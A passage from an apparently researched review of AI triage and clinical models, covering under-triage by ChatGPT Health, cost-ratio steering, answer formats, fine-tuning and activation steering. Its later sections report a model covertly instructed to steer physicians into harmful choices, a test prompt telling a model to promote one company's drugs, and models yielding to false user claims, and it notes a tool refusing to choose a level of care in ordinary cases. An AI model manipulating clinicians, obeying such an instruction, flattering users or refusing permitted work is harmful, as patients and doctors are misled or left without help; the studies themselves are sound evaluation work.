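In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, a remark from a friend or relative that played down the symptoms raised the share of responses that differed from the usual recommendation from 8 of 240 to 32 of 240. Thirty of those 32 responses stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes, while the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. Where only one answer was correct, such remarks had no significant effect on under-triage.

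Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. The under-triage rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher.

The product's crisis banner, which links to a US suicide helpline, is harder to explain as a matter of priorities. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms-only version and in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests don't make suicide less likely, so no sensible threshold for suicide risk would produce this pattern.

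### Telling a model what a missed emergency costs

ChatGPT Health might have missed emergencies because the underlying model couldn't distinguish them from milder cases, or because it needed too much certainty before recommending emergency care. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to separate these explanations in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They use the term "decision-analytic steering" for moving a model's decisions towards a stated set of costs.

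They reduced the four levels of care to the question of whether the patient needed the emergency department immediately. They then excluded the 384 responses for which the physicians had accepted either emergency care or a visit within 48 hours. This left 576 case variants, of which 64 were emergencies.

For each variant, they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, allowing only yes or no as an answer. They asked this second question once without priorities and once with each of seven cost ratios. The table shows the threshold each ratio implies.

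| Cost of a missed emergency : cost of a false alarm | Refer if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 1:100 | 99% |
| 1:10 | 91% |
| 1:5 | 83% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 5:1 | 17% |
| 10:1 | 9% |
| 100:1 | 1% |

Finally, the researchers calculated the cost ratio that best explained each model's decisions. If a model refers nearly everyone whose risk it puts above 20% and almost nobody below that, its implied ratio is 80:20, or 4:1. If the prompt had asked for 10:1, the model would have been less cautious than instructed. This method gives a precise target for following the instruction, which Kohane's Alignment Compliance Index lacked. The calculation doesn't require correct answers, so they ran it on all 1,248 available variants, including the textbook emergencies and the extra psychiatric cases.

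They tested six models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. Each ran at three levels of reasoning (the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers), for a total of 18 configurations.

All of them ranked patients well, with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.99 on the 576 variants. According to Mount Sinai's log, the model behind ChatGPT Health was GPT-5-mini with reasoning, which also ranked patients well. Yet ChatGPT Health found only 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The supplementary tables show about 50 unnecessary emergency referrals among 512 responses, which is roughly consistent with that rate. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no question was therefore about 86%, lower than the 89% a tool would score by never sending anyone to the emergency department.

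The other models in the main comparison were far more cautious when the prompt gave no priorities. They caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

Most of the configurations changed their decisions when the prompt stated a cost ratio, but some did so much more faithfully than others.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed the ratio closely | Followed the ratio closely |
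| GPT-5-mini | Barely moved | Followed the ratio closely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash | Barely moved | Followed the ratio closely |
| Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little | Moved in the right direction, but too little |

The Claude models fell furthest short at extreme ratios, such as 1:10 and 100:1. Prompts that stated the probability threshold instead of the costs produced similar results.

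These results show that a model can rank patients well and still be hard to steer. GPT-5-mini without reasoning ranked patients well, but the instruction had little effect on its decisions. A hospital that chose this model for its AUROC would have little control over how many patients the model sent in.

The configurations that barely moved stayed at ratios that strongly favoured avoiding missed emergencies, so they would have appeared to follow instructions if tested only with instructions to be cautious. Yamin and colleagues therefore recommend testing models across a range of priorities and reporting whether they reach each requested operating point.

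*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, partly addresses this question. It scores models under three sets of penalties. One deducts 50 points for treating an emergency patient locally instead of referring them, and another, meant for regions where hospitals are nearly full, deducts 8 points for the opposite mistake. But every model receives the same prompt template, which asks only for a decision and a one-sentence reason. The scores can show which model's default behavior suits which region, but they don't measure whether a model can adapt to all three sets of penalties.

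Following instructions closely is an advantage only if the instructions are sound. If someone entered a ratio of 100:1 as 1:100, the configurations that followed instructions most closely would do the most harm, while the Claude models' weaker response would limit the harm.

The instruction in the experiment was also more mathematical than a typical hospital's would be. Yamin and colleagues describe it as ordinary language, but in the example they print, they assign a cost of 10 to one error and 1 to the other, tell the model that it has training in decision analysis and ask it to minimise the expected cost. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model would respond if a manager wrote "be careful not to miss emergencies".

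### How much of the failure do priorities explain?

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage, but their results suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals didn't increase.

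A lower threshold alone would not normally do that, because it adds everyone whose risk lies between the old threshold and the new one, and that group usually includes some false alarms. ChatGPT Health's operating point lay below the ROC curve produced by GPT-5-mini's probabilities, so it missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini would have at the same false-alarm rate. Part of the improvement came from reaching the curve, and only the rest can have come from changing the threshold, which moves the operating point along the curve. The researchers acknowledge the gap and suggest that the product may not have followed a single consistent policy.

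It is also unclear where the reluctance to refer came from. When the prompt stated no priorities, the decisions of all 18 configurations, including GPT-5-mini, weighted missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms, some moderately and some strongly. If the underlying model tends to be cautious and the product built on it doesn't, something else in the product or the test must explain the difference. OpenAI has not disclosed the system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration, and the version that the Mount Sinai team tested is no longer available. The product's published decisions matched those of GPT-5-mini with reasoning more closely than those of any other model tested, which supports the identification of the underlying model but doesn't show what OpenAI added to it.

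The small number of emergencies weakens the AUROCs as well. They measure how well a model ranked variants of four emergency vignettes above variants of 32 others, so a model that handled asthma and ketoacidosis well would score highly however it handled a heart attack. When the researchers used all 1,248 variants, they counted 640, from 20 scenarios, as emergencies, and the AUROCs fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. Stating a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught by roughly 30%, and unnecessary referrals rose marginally. The main finding therefore holds on a broader set of conditions. But for most of those 640 variants, the physicians had also accepted a visit within 48 hours, so a careful doctor could defend some of the "missed emergencies".

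### Did the answer format cause the missed emergencies?

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) of Macquarie University in Sydney blame the test format. They argue that people don't ask chatbots for a single letter, and that forcing a model to answer with one can turn sound advice into a recorded error. They gave five models the same asthma case 25 times with the four lettered options and 25 times without them. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

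| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The effect is very large for the GPT and Gemini models, but it comes from one case. Across 17 scenarios, rewriting the prompts as everyday messages and dropping the exam-style instructions raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. Language models wrote the scenarios under a doctor's direction, and two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged which level of care each free-text answer recommended.

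The results changed again when the group used the Mount Sinai team's original prompts for the symptoms-only versions of the two emergencies. GPT-5.2 now chose emergency care in all 16 variants of each, although it still had to pick a letter. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made no errors on the group's own asthma case, chose it in only 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants. GPT-5.2 failed with the lettered format on one description of asthma and succeeded with it on another, so the format can't be the only cause of its failures. The group could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and did not test GPT-5-mini.

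In a follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three smaller open models to find where the format makes a difference. They rewrote the 60 original vignettes as conversational messages and changed only whether the lettered options followed. Leaving out the options raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 percentage points but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B by 10 points. It also lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by 6.7 points, though that difference could be due to chance.

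The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a vignette was an emergency. While the models processed the description of the patient, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. Just before the model answered, the AUROC under multiple choice was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53, close to chance, for Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that the format matters mainly when a model turns its information about the patient into an answer.

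This fits Yamin's argument that a model can contain the relevant information and still make a poor decision. It is weaker evidence about why that happens. The signal before the answer faded about as much in free text as under multiple choice, so the fading alone can't explain why the two formats gave different results. Gemma 3 4B, the model that multiple choice hurt most, also kept the strongest signal. A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered internal features associated with the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

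The explanation for Gemma 3 4B is more mundane. The model tended to choose "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the right answer was 24 to 48 hours. Shuffling which letter stood for which level of care raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it achieved in free text. Something about the original order of the options was causing errors, and a product builder could have discovered this without access to the model's internals.

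The format may also account for some of the improvement that Yamin's team attributes to stated priorities. ChatGPT Health put every emergency it missed in the 24-to-48-hour category. A question about whether to go to the emergency department has no such middle option, so a model that would have chosen it has to answer yes or no. Neither group tested the original four-letter prompt with the cost ratios added, which would help separate the two explanations because the priorities would change while the format stayed the same.

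OpenAI also pointed to the artificial setting. According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson said that the Mount Sinai study evaluated immediate decisions under controlled conditions, whereas in real use follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the risk assessment. The company also described the product as a work in progress. The point about follow-up questions is fair, since the prompt ruled them out. But real conversations could produce worse results as well as better ones, because patients leave out symptoms or describe them misleadingly, and few know their carbon dioxide level.

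### The same test on OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, the platform for clinicians, did much better on emergencies when Jia and colleagues gave it the same 960 prompts.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Under-triaged without test results | 46.9% | 25% |
| Under-triaged with test results | 56.2% | 0% |
| Home-care cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
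| Odds ratio for reassuring remarks | 11.7 | 1.08 |

The lettered format doesn't make every product miss emergencies. OpenEvidence no longer missed any when given test results, which makes sense for a tool whose users are used to reading lab values. ChatGPT Health missed slightly more with test results, although that increase may well be chance.

OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level of care in 65 of the 960 responses. All 65 were responses to symptoms-only prompts for which the right answer was to stay at home or book a routine visit. These refusals can't delay emergency treatment, but they don't help the user.

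The comparison doesn't show whether OpenEvidence ranks patients better or just refers them more readily. Both products over-triaged about two thirds of the home-care cases, but when ChatGPT Health did so, it usually suggested a scheduled appointment and never sent the patient to the emergency department. This over-triage rate is different from the false-alarm rate that Yamin's team plotted, so it can't show where OpenEvidence would fall on a ROC curve.

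### Setting the threshold outside the model

A model that follows a cost ratio perfectly can still make the wrong decisions if its probabilities are wrong. For example, a model that understates every risk by half and follows a 5:1 instruction is in effect using a ratio of 2:1. The steering measure would still show 5:1, because it compares the model's decisions with the model's own probabilities. This is a practical concern because Yamin and colleagues found that most of the configurations were poorly calibrated.

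They propose a workaround. A hospital's doctors review a modest sample of local cases and state a cost ratio. Software then finds the cut-off in the model's stated probabilities that would have produced the lowest total cost on those cases. The hospital can then apply that cut-off to new patients itself, using the model only to estimate risk. The method works as long as the model ranks patients well and its errors stay stable, even if the model doesn't follow prompts. Anyone can also inspect the cut-off. In the study, though, the researchers chose the best cut-offs and scored them on the same vignettes, so results with new patients will probably be somewhat worse.

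The hospital would have to ask for the probability that the patient has an emergency, not the model's confidence in its own advice, which has been a poor guide in several tests. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. In the peer review file, the Mount Sinai team reports that even this small difference was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for how hard each vignette was. Newer models may be improving in this respect. *ELICITED* (2026), which tests triage through simulated conversations, found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient.

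A hospital or developer can also state its priorities as limits on each kind of error. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set such limits for a symptom assistant before testing it on 772 simulated cases. To meet a limit, the whole 95% confidence interval for that kind of error had to fall below it.

| Error | Limit | Result | 95% confidence interval |
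|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases under-triaged | 5% | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% |
| Non-urgent cases under-triaged | 15% | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% |
| Cases over-triaged | 30% | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% |

The assistant was well within the limit on over-triage but exceeded both limits on under-triage, so its decisions were less cautious than its developers' targets allowed. A lower threshold would increase over-triage, which the limit leaves room for. It might also bring under-triage below the limits, but that depends on how highly the system ranks the patients it missed, which the error counts alone don't show.

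## Which ways of steering a model work on clinical tasks?

The developers of the symptom assistant that failed to meet its under-triage limits could make it more cautious without moving a threshold. The table lists four methods, ordered by how deeply they intervene in a model.

| Method | What changes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The text the model reads | Anyone who can write to the model |
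| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Whoever holds the parameters, or a customer whose supplier offers the service |
| Control markers | The parameters during training, then a short code in the prompt | Anyone, once a developer has trained the marker |
| Activation steering | The model's internal numbers while it works | Whoever runs the model on their own computers |

The deeper methods take more access and more skill, but in clinical tests they have not reliably worked better.

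### Prompt wording

*Directing Generalist Vision-Language Models to Interpret Medical Images Across Populations* (2024) introduced steerability as a test of models that read images. The researchers varied the prompts they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 with Vision and Google's Gemini Pro Vision on three tasks: detecting malignant skin lesions, identifying abnormal chest X-rays, and telling tumour tissue from connective tissue in microscope images. Gemini did better on all three. With the best prompts, its balanced accuracy was 0.67 for skin lesions, 0.75 for chest X-rays and 0.81 for tissue, where 0.5 is chance.

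Wording also changed how the models traded sensitivity against specificity, and the trade-off varied with the type of image and the patient group. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this because it averages the two. A score of 0.67 could mean a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%, which would send many people with harmless moles for a biopsy. It could also mean a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 90%, which would miss more than half of the cancers. A doctor who rephrased a question could switch from one to the other without noticing. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) cites an evaluation of 515 radiology images in which GPT-4 with Vision was similarly unbalanced, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 32.3%. It raised a false alarm for about two thirds of the images without the abnormality.

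Both models in the 2024 study were worse at detecting abnormalities on darker skin, in older patients' X-rays and in images with extreme pixel intensities. Their safeguards against interpreting medical images were also unreliable. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Small open models, at least, are still sensitive to wording. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested two general models, LLaVA and Gemma, and their medically trained counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. For each of four diseases, they chose 50 images with the disease and 50 without, and asked about every image in six wordings. MedGemma classified 56% of the chest X-rays correctly when "pneumonia" was option A and "no pneumonia" was option B, and 75% when the options were swapped.

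They report the share of correct answers and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged images that show the disease. Together, these determine the operating point for each wording, as the table shows for the two medical models.

| Question about the chest X-ray | MedGemma: sensitivity | MedGemma: false alarms | LLaVA-Med: sensitivity | LLaVA-Med: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
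| Two options, "pneumonia" first | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two options, "no pneumonia" first | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Does it contain pneumonia? | 44% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 54% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Is it abnormal? | 62% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Is it normal? | about 67% | about 27% | 100% | 100% |

Depending on the wording, LLaVA-Med flagged either every patient or none. Its accuracy was therefore 50% with every wording, and it never distinguished sick patients from healthy ones. MedGemma had some ability to do so. Swapping the answer options let it find 19 more of the 50 pneumonia cases without any more false alarms, so the original order was a bad prompt. Asking whether the image was abnormal found a few more cases than swapping the options did, but caused 13 false alarms. With only 50 images in each group, small differences between rows could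 be due to chance.

The prompt also affected how often the models refused to answer. Across the four diseases, dropping the instruction to answer in one word raised MedGemma's refusal rate from 1% to 38% and LLaVA's from 0% to 72%.

McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether one-word answers were hiding what the models could detect in the images. They asked each model to describe the image in detail, then had GPT-5.1 decide from the description alone whether the disease was present. This raised F1 scores by 10 to 23 points on tasks of intermediate difficulty, but performance on the hardest tasks remained poor. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, better questions closed part of a steerability gap but left a producibility gap.

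Larger models have a similar limit. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested 25 models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of unusual anatomy, such as a hand with six fingers or two kidneys fused into one. The questions were simple, such as how many kidneys the image showed. The models' accuracy averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy, compared with 91% and 83% for three medical students. GPT-5 was the best model on the unusual images, with 43.9% correct. When the kidneys had fused, the models answered "two" 96% of the time.

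Telling the models that rare variants were possible raised accuracy on the unusual images by 4 to 14 points for all but one of the models compared, whose accuracy fell by 6 points. Telling them to act as medical experts did not help. Worked examples did not close the gap, and changing the amount of reasoning altered accuracy on these images by only 1 to 4 points. When the researchers wrongly suggested that the anatomy was unusual, the models began to fail on ordinary images. The prompt had changed the models' prior assumptions, which still influenced their answers more than the images did.

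Mayer and colleagues also tried a small set of questions about clinical decisions. Three models did better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy because they tended to choose the more cautious treatment whatever the image showed, and this happened to be right for the unusual cases. A hospital that tested only such cases could mistake this caution for an ability to read the scans.

Prompts select among the things a model can already do. If a model can distinguish patients with a disease from those without it, the wording of the prompt can help set the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Otherwise, rewording only trades one kind of error for the other. Evaluators can tell which is happening by recording sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for each wording. The newest models in Mayer's test date from 2025, and later ones may well detect more, but the same check applies to them.

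### Fine-tuning and specialised medical models

Fine-tuning usually adjusts the model's own parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a version that uses less computing power. It keeps those parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. A hospital can use LoRA itself with an open model.

Developers have also trained specialised models on large amounts of medical material. According to Patil and colleagues, Google's Med-PaLM models showed that this training could substantially improve answers to medical questions. But Patil and colleagues consider exam-style scores a weak signal now, because leading models score close to the maximum and may have seen the questions in training.

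Images allow a clearer comparison. *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares general and medical models before and after light fine-tuning. The table shows AUROCs for CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, and BiomedCLIP, its counterpart trained on biomedical images. The method in the "simple classifier" column leaves the part of CLIP that processes images unchanged and trains only a classifier on its output.

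| Images | BiomedCLIP as supplied | CLIP as supplied | CLIP + simple classifier | CLIP + LoRA | BiomedCLIP + LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Skin lesions | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

After light fine-tuning, the general model did at least as well as the medical one on these three tasks. Medical training could still help, since another medical model, MedCLIP, reached 0.90 on the chest X-rays after LoRA fine-tuning.

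On lymph-node tissue, CLIP was barely better than chance when researchers asked about the disease in words, yet a simple classifier on the same image data reached 0.95. CLIP's output already contained the information, but the text prompt failed to extract it. A poor result from prompting therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because a method that doesn't rely on words may still reveal it.

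The fine-tuned versions of CLIP, however, are no longer general-purpose tools. They score each disease on a fixed list, much like the older devices that read electrocardiograms. This makes them less flexible, but the hospital can apply its own threshold to the scores.

Medical training has had mixed effects on models that answer in words. In McLaughlin's test of brain tumour detection, MedGemma had an F1 score of 83, compared with 70 for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med scored only 25, compared with 66 for LLaVA. On skin cancer and breast cancer tissue, most of the models were near chance with or without medical training. Mayer's results suggest one reason why an average score can mislead. On images of typical anatomy, MedGemma was correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the general Gemma model of the same size. On unusual anatomy, MedGemma scored 33.0% and Gemma 37.0%. Medical training seems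 to have taught MedGemma what scans usually show, which doesn't help when a patient's anatomy is unusual.

Specialisation can also come with weaker safety. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, built MedGuard, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about ten aspects of safety. They include keeping patient data confidential, coping with misspelt or colloquial questions, and resisting a system prompt that says to recommend one company's drugs. The average scores of four of the 11 models, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

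| Model | Type | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | General | 0.67 |
| Meditron-70B | Medical | 0.29 |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | Medical | 0.22 |

Both medical models scored zero on confidentiality. Yang and colleagues think the additional medical training probably caused this weakness, which is plausible because textbooks and papers contain few examples of declining an improper request. But Meditron was built on Llama 2, which is older than the Llama 3 model in the table, and newer models were generally safer in this test. A model that struggles with multiple-choice instructions would also lose points, regardless of how it handles confidentiality. Comparing Meditron with the Llama 2 model it was built on would separate these explanations.

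Adding safety instructions to the prompts improved MedGuard scores only slightly and inconsistently, so a buyer can't count on a careful system prompt to fix a specialised model. All 11 models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products. For newer models, the disputed *Nature Medicine* comparison with OpenEvidence found a similar pattern in accuracy. Fine-tuning does reliably improve a model on the narrow task and type of image it was trained for.

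### Control markers

A control marker is a short code that a developer trains a model to associate with a setting. A user can add the marker to a prompt instead of finding wording that works, but can choose only from the settings the developer has trained.

ControlMed, a medical model from the Korean telecommunications company KT, has markers for how long it reasons before answering. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ControlMed*, trained it in three stages:

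1. They used another language model to create about 1.4 million medical training examples, just under a third of which contained written reasoning. From this mixture, the model learned to reason when a marker told it to and to answer directly otherwise.
2. They had a language model condense long pieces of reasoning into short, medium and long versions, and put the matching marker before each one. Training on these taught the model which length went with which marker.
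3. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A second model compared each answer with a reference answer. The reward was 1 if the answer matched and had the required format, and 0 if not.

The markers made the reasoning longer from each setting to the next. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on US medical licensing questions (MedQA), the health questions of a harder general exam (MMLU-Pro) and expert-level genetics questions (GPQA).

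| Reasoning | Licensing exam | Health | Genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 53.2 | 37.1 |
| Short | 71.3 | 57.8 | 27.0 |
| Medium | 71.2 | 60.4 | 38.6 |
| Long | 72.5 | 61.5 | 43.6 |
| Full, without a length marker | 78.0 | 61.4 | 40.2 |

On the licensing exam, the model scored much higher with reasoning than without it. Scores were almost the same with short, medium and long reasoning, and rose again only with full reasoning. In genetics, short reasoning was worse than none, although that may be chance if there were few questions. Longer reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues show one question on study design that ControlMed answered correctly with medium reasoning but incorrectly with full reasoning.

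Scores after each stage show what the markers contributed. The base model scored 58.7% on the licensing exam. With full reasoning, the model scored 77.7% after the first stage, 76.4% after the second and 78.0% after the third. Nearly all of the accuracy gain therefore came from the first stage. The second stage added control over length but lowered accuracy slightly, and the third stage recovered the loss.

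Lee and colleagues did not test ControlMed with doctors or patients, and they did not check whether the shorter settings affected anything besides length and accuracy. A hospital that chose a short setting to save time in triage could make its model less responsive to other instructions, as Yamin and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini's response to cost ratios.

### Changing a model's internal activations

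As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes those numbers directly. Someone who wanted a triage model to be more cautious could run it on many cautious answers and many incautious ones, record the activations at one point in the model, and average each group. The steering vector is the difference:

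v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

The next step is to add the vector to the activations h while the model works on a new case:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Real models use thousands of numbers at each of dozens of layers, but suppose a model used only three, and their averages were (0.6, 0.1, −0.2) for cautious answers and (0.2, 0.1, 0.0) for incautious ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (0.4, 0, −0.2). With α = 1.5, steering would add 0.6 to the first number, leave the second unchanged and subtract 0.3 from the third.

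This additive rule is the basic form of steering in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which examines what activations to build the vector from. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) added and subtracted vectors, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, to make a model more or less inclined to call an external software tool. One setting needed larger strengths because its activations were larger, so the same α can have different effects in different settings. A hospital can say what it wants from a cost ratio of 10:1, but it has to test the model to learn how α = 8 affects referrals.

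Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, built steering vectors from correct and incorrect answers to medical questions. A small classifier sorted each new question into triage, literature or patient advice and applied the matching vector. Steering raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-27B from 79% to 84% and that of PubMedBERT, a specialised medical model, from 81% to 85%. Errors on safety-critical questions fell from 18% to 11% for Gemma and from 14% to 9% for PubMedBERT. Random vectors had almost no effect, which suggests that the improvement depended on the direction of the vectors and not just on disturbing the model.

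The gains were similar in all nine models, but the test had only 216 true-or-false questions, so a gain of five percentage points is about 11 questions. Judging whether a textbook statement is true is also very different from triage. The paper's averages for the nine steered models are slightly inconsistent, at 82% in the main results and 84% in the comparison of different versions of the method.

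A more elaborate method improved reports on chest X-rays. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates activations into a much longer list of features, here 32,768, with at most 64 active at a time. They picked about 500 features whose activity differed most between the reports with the most errors and those with the fewest. Then they switched off one feature at a time and counted the errors again. They marked the feature for suppression if errors fell and for strengthening if errors rose.

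When the model wrote a new report, they set the harmful features to zero and doubled the helpful ones. They then added only the resulting change to the original activations:

h′ = h + α × (translation back of the edited features − translation back of the unedited features)

Taking the difference avoids adding the autoencoder's reconstruction errors to the model. In early tests, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's output, errors included, made the reports much worse.

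The main score, which has a maximum of 100, is a weighted average of four measures of how well a report agrees with the radiologist's.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 31.5 | 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 33.3 | 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 25.0 | 29.2 | 17.0% |

The absolute improvement was 1.7 to 4.2 points, which is smaller than the relative gains suggest. The researchers chose the features using the measure with the greatest weight, a language model called GREEN that counts clinical errors, so some of the gain may be specific to that measure. But a separate measure of whether the reports describe the same findings also rose for all three models. GREEN scores also improved on X-rays from another collection without new training. As a small side effect, LLaVA-Rad's score for correctly labelling 14 common findings fell from 53.3 to 52.6.

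The features that improved reports overlapped strongly between the three models, but the features linked to errors differed. A hospital would therefore have to search again for features to suppress if it replaced its model, and presumably also after a substantial update.

Activation steering has done worst on triage. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested four ways of intervening in a model's internal processing. The researchers could distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly using the models' activations, but the models' answers lagged more than 50 percentage points behind. Only one method, which pushed the activations along a direction associated with truthfulness, corrected more errors than it caused. It worked only at high strength and fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed cases. Steering with a sparse autoencoder, the method that had improved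 X-ray reports, changed 3,695 features but corrected none of the missed cases.

Tests by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues suggest that one reason steering can fail is that information can be present in a model's activations without much influence on the answer, so strengthening it may do nothing. Steering can also make small improvements to many sentences in an X-ray report, whereas a missed emergency counts as corrected only if the whole decision changes.

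A hospital that runs its own model might benefit more from monitoring the model's internal hazard signal than from trying to strengthen it. A classifier could read the model's activations and alert a nurse whenever they indicated a hazard, even if the model's answer was reassuring. The hospital would first have to check that the classifier works on its own patients, because test vignettes may contain telltale phrases that real patients don't use.

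## When should a clinical model refuse to follow instructions?

Prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering can make a model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed a model to steer 225 physicians towards harmful choices. Harmful decisions made up 49% of the total, compared with 2% when the same model had proper instructions. A hospital therefore needs a model that refuses harmful instructions but still follows the rest.

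### Instructions, claims and who makes them

A clinical model can follow instructions that change how it does its job. For example, a doctor can ask for shorter answers, and a hospital can require its own antibiotic protocol. But the model should not change its medical answer because a request assumes something false or a user keeps repeating a demand, and it should not approve an unsafe dose, no matter who asks.

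Most of this pressure isn't malicious. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) distinguishes patients who press for care that guidelines advise against from people who deliberately try to extract harmful material. A patient who insists on antibiotics for a cold means no harm, so a filter for malicious requests would not stop the model from agreeing.

A common way to settle conflicts between instructions is to rank them by source. The developer's safety rules come first, then the hospital's system prompt, then the user's messages. Text in a retrieved document has no authority. Under this ranking, a patient can ask for simpler language but can't switch off the hospital's rule on maximum doses.

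Ranking instructions by source fails when a high-ranking source is wrong. One item in the MedGuard safety test is a system prompt with an instruction to recommend a particular company's drugs. A model that simply obeyed the higher-ranking source would recommend them.

A low-ranking source can also be right. Suppose the record lists no allergies, but a patient says that penicillin once made her throat swell. She has no authority over the hospital's protocol, but she may know more about her allergies than the record shows. The model can't determine whether her claim is true by ranking instructions, so it has to consider how well placed she is to know and what would happen if she were wrong. It can respond to a newly reported allergy immediately by suggesting another antibiotic. If she says instead that a recorded allergy is an error, someone should check before prescribing the drug. A patient's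 preference, such as declining surgery, can also change the right advice, even though it isn't evidence about the illness.

Ranking instructions by source also requires identifying the source, and often the only evidence is the user's own claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five open models in which users made false medical claims. When a user challenged a correct answer, the models switched to the false claim 9.0% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% if the user claimed to be a layperson. The system prompt should outrank the user, but putting the verified answer there lowered the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, although the effect was larger after adjustment for differences between questions and models.

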